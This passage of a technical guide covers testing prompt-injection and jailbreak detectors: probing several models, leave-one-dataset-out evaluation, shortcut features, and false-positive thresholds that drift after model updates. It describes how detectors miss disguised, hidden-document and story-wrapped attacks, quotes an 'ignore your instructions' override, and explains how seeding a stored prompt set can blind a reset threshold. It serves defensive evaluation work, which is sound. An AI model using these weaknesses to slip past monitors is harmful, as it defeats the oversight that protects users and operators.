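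One of the best-performing small models, OPT-125M, is a 2022 model without safety training. It may write something harmful whenever the topic is harmful, with or without a jailbreak. That is useful for a warning system, but it makes the model a poor guide to which jailbreaks will work on a production model.

### A panel of four models

These findings suggest testing on four models, again changing nothing else in the application.

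| Model | If a probe succeeds | If a probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Production model, exact version | The attack works now and needs a defence | The risk from this exact probe is lower, if the team tried it several times |
| Likely successor | The attack will still matter, or will start to matter, after the update | The team can lower its priority after the update, but not before |
| Model from another family | If it also works in production, it probably doesn't depend on one developer's training | The weakness may be specific to the production model's family |
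| Much weaker model | It is a candidate to try on the production model | It is a low priority if the model has the skills the attack needs, and untested otherwise |

The best choice for the much weaker model is one that does the application's ordinary work reliably but rarely refuses anything. Tests on a tiny model that can't use the tools will miss the most damaging attacks.

The team should find out whether the successor will be a new version of the same base model or a newly pretrained one, because a newly pretrained model is more likely to change which attacks work. Vendors often don't disclose this, so the team may have to measure it. Chang and colleagues could match a model to its pretraining run 98% of the time from its results on 50 random jailbreak prompts. They tested small models with the same kind of safety training, so this may be harder with commercial models. The same approach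 can also help the team choose a stand-in for the production model. The team could run 50 shared probes 20 times each on the production model and every candidate, which takes 1,000 requests per model, and pick the candidate whose success rates match best.

The team should spend the rest of its production requests on the probes that worked most reliably on the other three models and on a random sample of the probes that failed on all three. The random sample is needed because tests on the other models cannot find attacks that work only in production. If none of 60 randomly chosen failures works on the production model, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the remaining failures would.

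## Testing a detector on attacks it was not built from

A list of the attacks that work on the production model doesn't show whether a detector will flag them. Published detection rates rarely do either, because developers usually test a detector on attacks from the same collections they built it with. In one small example, Maiorano's jailbreak rules flagged twice as many prompts from the collection used to revise them as from another collection.

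### Why a random split overstates quality

To build a detector, developers usually gather attacks and harmless texts from several public datasets, shuffle them, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. This test is less fair than it looks because both parts contain the same sources, templates and vocabulary, even though no test text appears in the training data.

Suppose someone made a dataset of 1,000 attacks by putting 50 harmful requests into each of 20 role-play stories. If the attacks are split randomly, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, each story appears about 40 times in the training data and 10 times in the test data. A detector that has memorised the 20 stories will flag every test attack, but it may miss every attack that uses a new story.

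Many public datasets also contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector can give the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. For instance, a collection of office emails from the company Enron contains only harmless texts, while LLMail, from a Microsoft competition, contains only attacks, each written as an email with a "Subject:" and a "Body:". A detector could score well on both just by telling the two formats apart.

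Cross-validation doesn't test a detector on attacks from new sources. In the usual version, the developer shuffles the texts, cuts them into five parts and trains five detectors, testing each on the part left out of its training, but all five parts come from the same sources.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A stricter test holds out whole datasets. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have done this for years, and Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to prompt attacks. The procedure has six steps:

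1. Collect attacks and harmless texts from as many independent sources as possible, and record the source of each text. Merge sources that are really one. Fomin merged two collections of attempts to extract a password because they used the same system prompt.
2. Remove one source entirely.
3. Train the detector on all the others, and choose its settings using only those.
4. Run it on the removed source and save every score.
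5. Put that source back, remove the next and train a new detector from scratch, until each source has been left out once.
6. Report the result for each source as well as the total.

Fomin used 18 datasets (17 after two were merged) with 105,000 texts, 47% of them attacks. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a model's activations at the end of the input. Fomin built them on four models, ranging in size from Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters to Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

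The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin therefore pools the scores from all the left-out datasets and calculates a single AUC.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when it was tested on whole datasets left out of training. It ranked a harmless text above an attack in 88 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with 4 in the ordinary test. The AUC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma (a point is 0.01 of AUC), 8.4 on Llama, and 15.4 and 16.5 on the two Qwen models.

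Pooling may account for part of the gap. The scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.8 from another. But a deployed detector has a fixed threshold, and at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the results for single datasets also fell. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy (the share of texts classified correctly) when the rest of the dataset was in the training data and when it wasn't:

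| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error the classifier makes on them is a false positive. Its error rate on these emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data contained no Enron emails. A company that relied on the 0.8% figure when deploying the detector could get more than 20 times as many false alarms on office email as it expected.

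The small drop on SafeGuard may only mean that other datasets contain similar texts. Fomin warns that when datasets share methods, leaving out one of them still overstates performance. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections Maiorano used, are the only datasets of plain harmful requests in Fomin's study. When Fomin left them out of training one at a time, the classifier detected 71.1% of their combined prompts, compared with 44.6% when both were left out at once.

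Fomin also found that 10.5% of the texts had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, so the classifiers had already seen some of the harmless texts in the "unseen" datasets, and the measured false-positive rates are probably too low. The results on the left-out datasets may be slightly too good for Gemma and Qwen, because Fomin used them to choose which layer of each model the classifier reads, contrary to step 3.

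Detection of some attacks depended heavily on the model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools, was left out of training, the classifier on Llama detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the one on the smallest Qwen model detected none. A team therefore can't assume that a published detection rate for an activation classifier applies to the same method on another model.

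Classifiers like Fomin's train in minutes, so repeating the procedure 17 times is quick. Repeating it with handwritten rules is harder, because an analyst can't forget a dataset after reading it. A team that writes its own rules should set aside a few sources before anyone reads them, or have different analysts write rules from different sources.

### What classifiers learn instead of intent

Fomin tested whether a classifier could be relying on the source of a text by training another classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. With the unprocessed internal states, it was right 89.1% of the time. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

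Fomin then looked for "shortcuts", features that help only because of which datasets happen to be in the training data. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight in the attack classifier to less than half, or reversed the weight's sign. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56%.

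Fomin tried seven standard fixes to stop detectors from relying on whatever identifies the dataset, and none closed the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the numbers of attacks and harmless texts, training against a second classifier that tries to guess the dataset, and deleting the shortcut features. Overall results on left-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst fix deleted the 16 directions in the internal state that best identified the dataset. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, which suggests that some of the information that identifies the dataset also identifies the attack.

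Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The evidence therefore wouldn't support a claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't make one.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *False Sense of Security* that activation classifiers for malicious inputs mostly learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. Simple methods that count short sequences of words did about as well. If so, access to the model's internal states adds little, and the detector works more like a long keyword list than its design suggests.

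*The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models when researchers removed the most revealing words. An AUC below 0.10 means the classifier rates a harmless text as more suspicious than an attack more than 90% of the time, whereas a classifier that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5. One possible explanation is that harmless texts also contain a few suspicious words, so an attack without any looks safer than they do.

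According to the same paper, such classifiers often do almost perfectly on datasets they weren't trained on. So a detector can pass the leave-one-dataset-out test by counting keywords if the datasets share a vocabulary. To catch this, a team needs pairs of texts that use the same words for different purposes, such as "Write an email that tricks staff into sharing their passwords" and "Write an email that warns staff about tricks to get their passwords". The paper also proposes training on such pairs, which helped in a pilot study.

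### Harmless look-alikes, new formats and disguises

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how detectors behave when harmless text resembles attacks. They trained three detectors on about 27,000 texts: a word-counting model and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also wrote a list of keywords and patterns before running any tests, as Maiorano had. The table gives the trained detectors' results at a threshold of 0.5. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score, where 1 is the best possible.

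| Test | Keyword rules | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the ordinary test set | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Harmless texts flagged, ordinary test set | 0% | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless texts about security and AI flagged | 22.9% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 38.3% |
| Harmless texts flagged after a change of format | – | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| Disguised attacks detected | – | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

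The short list of keyword rules flagged about 72 of the 2,070 attacks in the ordinary test set (3.5%) but 337 of the 1,472 harmless texts about security and AI (23%), more than six times the rate. A better list would probably find more attacks, since 29% of those in the collection explicitly tell the model to disregard its instructions. But longer lists also flag more harmless text.

The trained detectors found nearly all the attacks in the ordinary test, so they are far more useful than the rules for attacks that resemble the training data. But they also flagged more harmless look-alikes than the rules did. DeBERTa flagged 31% of the look-alikes from public chat and instruction collections. Raising the threshold would help little, because in one training run about a third of all the look-alikes scored 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, so the rates are much higher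 than most companies would see on ordinary traffic. A company whose customers ask about security could see rates closer to these.

To test a change of format, Shire and Kim altered each of 333 of the harmless look-alikes in three ways. They wrapped it in JSON (a format that software tools use to return data), buried it in other text, or added an opening that resembles a system prompt. The detectors flagged about 80% of the altered texts. An agent that reads tool output all day would receive much of its harmless text in such forms, though that text would not usually be about security.

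The disguised attacks used digits in place of letters, look-alike characters from other alphabets and invisible characters. The training data contained all three disguises, so the detectors had learned to recognise them. The figures for these attacks are therefore less impressive than they look, and they give no evidence about new disguises.

DistilBERT's detection rate fell to 43.5% on attacks written in the vocabulary of programming, while the word-counting model's was 91.6%. Both flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, although DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs. A team that looked only at DistilBERT's average F1 across medicine, law, finance and programming (0.89) would miss both its low detection rate in programming and its false alarms in law.

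Ready-made detectors vary just as much. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector found 85.8% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test set and flagged 21.6% of the harmless inputs that resembled attacks. In Fomin's tests, what appears to be the same detector found every attempt to extract a password but only 8% of injections hidden in emails, documents and tool output. A buyer can't tell how well a detector will work without testing it on the kind of attack the product will face.

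Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the ranking of detectors changes with the test data. They trained several kinds of detector on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the Deepset collection, then tested them on three combinations of unseen sources. Fine-tuned language models did best on data like that used in training and on a mixture of HarmBench attacks and everyday instructions. A word-counting model was unexpectedly competitive when the harmless texts contained typical attack words. A team that chooses the top detector in a public comparison may therefore get one that works poorly on its own traffic.

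Akinrele and Gowda also built a score from handwritten rules for spotting attempts to gain authority in a message. For example, an attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, and a fake marker for a system message adds 3.1. The score falls by 1.2 if the text mentions a class, research or defence and shows no sign of an override, an evasion or a harmful subject. This is safer than the plain exception for educational wording that Maiorano suggested, because an attacker can't cancel out an override by adding "for a training course". Adding the score to a fine-tuned language model modestly improved results in some tests but not in others.

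### Rules that held up on new users

Some defences have done better on cases they weren't built from. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, protected a personal assistant that plans trips, looks for property or buys insurance by talking to companies' AI agents. Some of those agents try to extract personal data or steer the assistant into doing something the user didn't want.

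The assistant sits behind two filters, called firewalls. One converts each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as the price per night and the star rating, and ordinary software then deletes anything that doesn't fit. The other makes the user's data less precise before the assistant sees it, so that a home address becomes a region. A language model wrote the rules for both from logs of earlier conversations involving two invented user profiles. It used only harmless conversations to write the rules for the form, but also used a sample of 38 attacks to write the rules about personal data.

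Without the firewalls, attempts to extract personal data during travel planning succeeded 88.5% of the time against an assistant that used GPT-5. With them, the rate was 6.4% for the two profiles used to build the rules and 9.1% for two new profiles. For three other models, the rate was also less than 3 points higher on the new profiles. Each rate is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points, so the difference between the old and new profiles could be due to chance.

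The rules also seemed to need few examples. When the researchers rewrote them from a quarter of the logs, none of 12 attempts to extract data succeeded, and one of 12 attempts to manipulate the assistant did. These counts are too small to show much, since zero successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%.

New user profiles are a much easier test than new datasets. Both sets of profiles come from the same benchmark, with the same kinds of attack, so by Fomin's standard the rules were not tested on an unseen source. The first firewall's design is a better reason to expect it to work on new attacks. It lets through only a list of permitted content rather than trying to recognise attacks, so it blocks "ignore your instructions" however it is phrased, because the form has no field for it. No list can cover every hotel or airline, so the software replaces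 each name with a numbered label, which stops an instruction disguised as a hotel's name from reaching the assistant.

The form can't stop an attack that fits its fields. About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation successes involved real products that the user didn't need, and an agent could also enter a false price. If a furniture retailer used a refund form with an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list, hidden instructions in an invoice would never reach the assistant, but a customer could still falsely report a broken chair. The approach also works only for conversations that fit a form, which rules out many general-purpose assistants.

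### Google's fixes for long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes are activation classifiers. The work informed the classifiers that Google has since deployed in its Gemini products.

The researchers kept some kinds of text out of the training data, including very long prompts and jailbreaks. They also took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and for testing from another. The table shows how often several detectors missed three kinds of attack, and how often they flagged long harmless prompts. In the automated jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each harmful request inside a story.

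| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention classifier, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention classifier, long prompts added to training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Classifier with ten-token windows, short training prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
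| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Averaging over so much text makes a harmful request of a few dozen words hard to detect. An attention classifier weights some tokens more heavily than others, but it also missed most of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts.

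Adding long prompts to the training data nearly eliminated the problem but made training take 22 times as much compute. A fix that needed less compute was to change how the classifier combines its scores. The modified classifier calculates a weighted average of the scores for every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, so a short harmful passage counts in full wherever it appears. This worked almost as well without any long training prompts.

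Google's researchers also combined a classifier with a language model. The classifier handles the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide.

None of this did much against automated jailbreaks. The classifier with ten-token windows, which the researchers chose for further experiments, still missed 42.5% of them, and the researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The overall error rate of 2.64% obscures these misses because its formula counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

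Kramár and colleagues succeeded where Fomin's seven fixes failed partly because they knew which difference between training and production was causing the errors. They could design the classifier for long prompts, whereas Fomin's fixes had to suppress every trace of a dataset without knowing which traces mattered. But the long prompts weren't fully held out, since the researchers changed the design after seeing earlier classifiers fail on them. The result shows that a team can fix a difference it has identified, but it doesn't show that the detector will work when production differs in a way nobody anticipated.

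A team can list many such differences in advance, including long messages, JSON and legal vocabulary, and train or design for each, but it can't list the attacks that people will invent. The two firewalls around the personal assistant restrict what other agents can tell the assistant and how much it knows about its user, so they don't have to recognise an attack.

### Building a held-out set

The following steps would avoid most of the problems above:

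1. Split by source. Put whole datasets on one side or the other, never half of each. Every paraphrase, translation and encoded version of a text belongs on the same side as the original, a rule that Shire and Kim applied before making their split.
2. Remove near-duplicates between the two sides, because different collections often copy the same texts. Shire and Kim compared short sequences of characters and removed texts above a similarity of 0.90. This misses copies in different words, so someone should also read a sample.
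3. Include harmless text that uses attack vocabulary. When Shire and Kim added harmless look-alikes to the training data, false positives nearly disappeared on the look-alikes they had written themselves but mostly remained on those from public collections. A team should therefore collect real messages as well as writing its own, and add pairs that use the same words for different purposes. Two people should label a sample independently, because a mislabelled attack would count as a false alarm.
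4. Include the formats that production uses, such as attachments, tool output and very long messages, for both attacks and harmless text.
5. Freeze the set before anyone tunes the detector, and store a hash of the file.
6. Never revise the detector on it, which is the mistake Maiorano made with AdvBench. The team should hold back two or three sets from the start, so that it has a fresh one after each major revision.
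7. Report the detection rate for each source of attacks and the false-positive rate for each source of harmless text. Fomin's classifier on Llama detected 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out and 42.8% of HarmBench, and an average of the two would describe neither.

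## Checking the alarm threshold on real traffic and after model updates

AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text, but analysts only see the alarms at one threshold. When traffic changes or a vendor updates the model, a detector can rank messages almost as well as before and still raise fifteen times as many false alarms, or miss half the attacks it used to flag.

### A million requests and a hundred attacks

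Suppose a production system receives one million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. Its detection rules catch 30% of attacks and wrongly flag 7.7% of harmless requests, as Maiorano's jailbreak rules did in OpenSearch. Each day they would flag 30 attacks and about 77,000 harmless requests, so roughly one alarm in 2,600 would be real. Reviewing a day's alarms at one minute each would take about 160 eight-hour shifts.

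A false-positive rate of 1% would still produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, or 21 shifts of work, for the same 30 real alarms.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 76,992 | 30 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 | 2.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30 | 23% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because raising a threshold to cut false alarms usually lowers the detection rate. Catching more attacks would help much less than cutting false alarms. Even if the rules caught all 100 attacks, a 7.7% false-positive rate would still mean 770 false alarms for each real one.

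The last column is the precision, a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f), where a is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A team can measure d and f in tests, but it rarely knows a. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible attack rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, 8.3% if one in 1,000 is, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is.

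The same paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. Suppose 5,000 of the million requests ask for a refund, and 60 of the 100 attacks are among them. Rules with a 30% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 18 real alarms and about 50 false ones. The other 40 attacks would go unchecked, so this works only if they can do little harm.

Published tests rarely use realistic attack rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attack in the record of an agent's actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. If 2% of sessions were attacks, one of the paper's own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one.

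Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. Its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were the suspicious-looking kind. The false-positive rate in the formula therefore has to come from the traffic that the system receives.

### How the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

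Detector scores can all rise by the same amount, which keeps messages in the same order but pushes more of them over a fixed alarm threshold. In the invented example below, harmless messages score 0 on average and attacks score 3, both with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The team sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless messages, and never changes it.

| | AUC | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged |
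|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

The AUC is the same in each row because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a team that checks only the AUC would miss the change.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On one benchmark, its AUC was almost the same with Llama 3.3 70B (0.930) as with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934). With the published decision rule, both versions flagged about 90% of hijacked sessions, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless ones and the Claude version 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about one alarm in ten would be real with Llama and one in three with Claude.

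Retraining a detector can change its best threshold a lot, even when the data stays the same. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim trained the text classifier DeBERTa five times with different random seeds, each time picking the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A team that retrains a detector should therefore check the old threshold before reusing it.

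### Sixteen model updates with the threshold left alone

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much updating the target model changes an activation classifier's false-positive rate, using open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple activation classifiers to recognise harmful requests, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then updated the model without changing the classifier or threshold. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

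All nine cases in the first phase started from a base model, which has had no training as a chat assistant. In most of them, the developer's chat version replaced the base model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases. In the second phase, nearly all of the nine cases were updates from one chat-trained model to another. The rate at least doubled in two of the nine cases and fell by more than half in one.

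The worst case came in the first phase, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 cases. At a million requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful requests flagged, before → after | AUC, before → after |
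|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B base to chat version | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
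| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The top ratio is 17.4 rather than 15.0 (15.12 ÷ 1.01) because the ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

Most production teams move between chat models, so the second phase is closer to their situation. One of the two updates that doubled the false-positive rate in that phase started from a base model. Of the eight updates between chat-trained models, one doubled the rate and one cut it to about a twentieth. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that updates to base models are more dangerous, because the phases also differed in how the models received the text. In the first phase, the chat models got plain text without their usual formatting.

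Some of the smaller increases could also be noise. A threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts misses its target slightly even when nobody changes the model. Shire and Kim allowed for this in a stricter test of the seven first-phase updates measured with one dataset. They found clear damage in two of them at a 1% target and in six at a 5% target.

A model update can also make a classifier rank inputs less accurately. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept activation classifiers fixed while changing two open models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Classifiers that detect personal data degraded most. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*,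 also found little damage from quantisation, but AUC fell by roughly 8 to 10 points after they fine-tuned one small model to refuse more.

Shire and Kim saw much smaller drops in AUC in their own fine-tuning tests. They could not explain the difference because the studies used different models, data and amounts of training. A team should therefore check both the ranking and the threshold after an update.

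### Predicting the new false-positive rate from two numbers

Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation (spread) of the harmless scores explain most of the change. Their "two-moment model" shifts and rescales the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counts how many reach the old threshold.

The spread of harmless scores matters because only the highest ones set off alarms. In the invented example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 without changing the average would increase the false-positive rate from 1% to about 2.6%.

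The researchers registered their predictions for 63 second-phase measurements before they had any scores to check them against. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of them, but many of those rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to predict. The model was that close for 17 of the 22 rates that had moved, compared with 9 when it used only the average.

The model explains the change after the fact, because it calculates the false-positive rate of a set of harmless prompts from those prompts' own scores. Shire and Kim therefore also tested a version that estimates the rate from a separate set of stored harmless prompts. In the first phase, across all the layers they examined, it flagged 91.8% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only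 1.9% of the cases with at least a twofold change. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold worked about as well as the estimate (93.6% and 88.6%), so most teams can use the count instead of the formula.

### Re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts

To correct the threshold after an update, the team runs its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resets the threshold on the new scores so that it again flags 1% of the prompts. This needs no new labels or retraining. With 1,000 stored prompts, it brought the average false-positive rate back to 0.98–1.02 times the target in all nine first-phase cases.

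Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the classifier flagged 39.6% of harmful requests before the update and 35.1% after the team reset the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate. The earlier apparent jump to 79.1% came from a higher false-positive rate. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, or the new threshold will be tuned to past customers.

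Contamination is a more serious weakness. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts in the store would therefore push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim added ten such prompts, the reset classifiers flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful requests. Five such prompts cut the detection rate by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases.

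An attacker would need to get those prompts into the store, for example by sending them while the team is collecting "ordinary" messages. They could also get in by accident, if someone fills the store with old messages that nobody had reported as attacks. Since only the top scores set the threshold, a person can guard against both by reading the 20 or 30 highest-scoring messages each time.

Teams that skip the store and adjust the threshold until the number of alarms returns to its usual level would mistake a wave of attacks for a fault in the detector. Shire and Kim simulated this with a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank in live traffic. When harmful requests rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during the update, the detection rate on one dataset fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. Abbasi and colleagues adjusted detectors for agents that used unfamiliar tools by matching the old alarm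 rate on 200 unlabelled sessions. This reduced one detector's false alarms, but another's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%.

Duan proposes a different repair that maps the new model's internal states back onto the old ones so that the old classifier can be used on them. This restored the AUC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that a threshold could still be wrong afterwards. With one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cases, so the team has to count false positives after this repair too.

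### Misses with near-certain scores

Thresholds can also fail when the model stays the same and the attacks change. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three ready-made text classifiers, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family. For each, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of direct attacks and ordinary questions, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% for one classifier on jailbreaks to 97% for another on instructions hidden in documents, such as telling the model to answer in emoji.

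Biswas also measured "severity", the average confidence that a missed attack was harmless. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly a result of the definition. For example, one threshold was 0.004, so any attack that scored below it had a severity of at least 0.996. The average scores of the missed attacks are better evidence. They were only 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases.

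These near-zero scores are a problem for systems that send only uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. The combined detector that Google's researchers tested works this way. An attack with a score near zero doesn't look uncertain, so the system would never send it for a second check.

Calibration error, a common quality measure, also hid these misses. A detector is well calibrated if, for instance, about a fifth of the messages it scores at 0.2 are attacks. The larger Prompt Guard model had a calibration error of only 0.06 on a set of 60 document attacks and 778 harmless documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up 7% of the set, so even scoring every attack as certainly harmless could add only about 0.07 to the overall error. In production, where attacks are far rarer, it would add almost nothing. A team should calculate this error for attacks separately.

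Biswas's results also include a case where re-setting the threshold couldn't help. ProtectAI's detector flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents at the frozen threshold, and its AUC on document attacks was below 0.45, worse than guessing. With the threshold raised until the detector flagged only 1% of those documents, it missed more than 98% of the attacks. The scores of attacks and harmless documents overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

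Qwen2.5 7B, a language model used as a judge, did better. It had an AUC of 0.909 on the hidden instructions, yet missed 80.5% of them at the frozen threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, a tenth of the 1% target, so the team could lower the threshold considerably. Biswas attributes the misses purely to the threshold. That is probably right, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks the judge would catch at a lower threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee a good detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

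### What an update changes for each kind of detector

Duan notes that text detectors are easier to reuse across models, because they don't read a model's internal states. Their catch rate can still change with the model.

Biswas ran the document attacks on two versions of Qwen2.5 and checked whether the detectors had flagged the ones that worked. The larger Prompt Guard model had flagged 40% of the attacks that worked on the 7-billion-parameter version and 47% of those that worked on the 3-billion-parameter version. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. The attacks this detector missed worked about as often as the ones it flagged, so it was no better at catching successful attacks than failed ones.

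| Detector | What an update to the target model can change | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule or separate text classifier | Which attacks succeed | Attack probes on the new model, to recalculate the catch rate |
| Activation classifier on the target model | Its scores, and which attacks succeed | Stored harmless messages, labelled attacks and attack probes |
| Separate language model used as a judge | Which attacks succeed; an update to the judge can also change its verdicts | Attack probes after either update, and both stored sets after an update to the judge |

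Text detectors still need regular threshold checks, because customers change too.

### A routine for checking and re-setting the threshold

1. Decide how many false alarms the analysts can handle. If they can review 500 a day and the system receives a million requests, the target false-positive rate is 0.05%, far stricter than the 1% common in research.
2. Collect harmless production messages, with the formats and languages that customers use. A 0.05% target needs a large store, because it would flag only five of 10,000 messages, too few to measure reliably. With 100,000 messages it would flag 50. Remove personal data, restrict who can add messages, and read the highest-scoring ones for hidden attacks.
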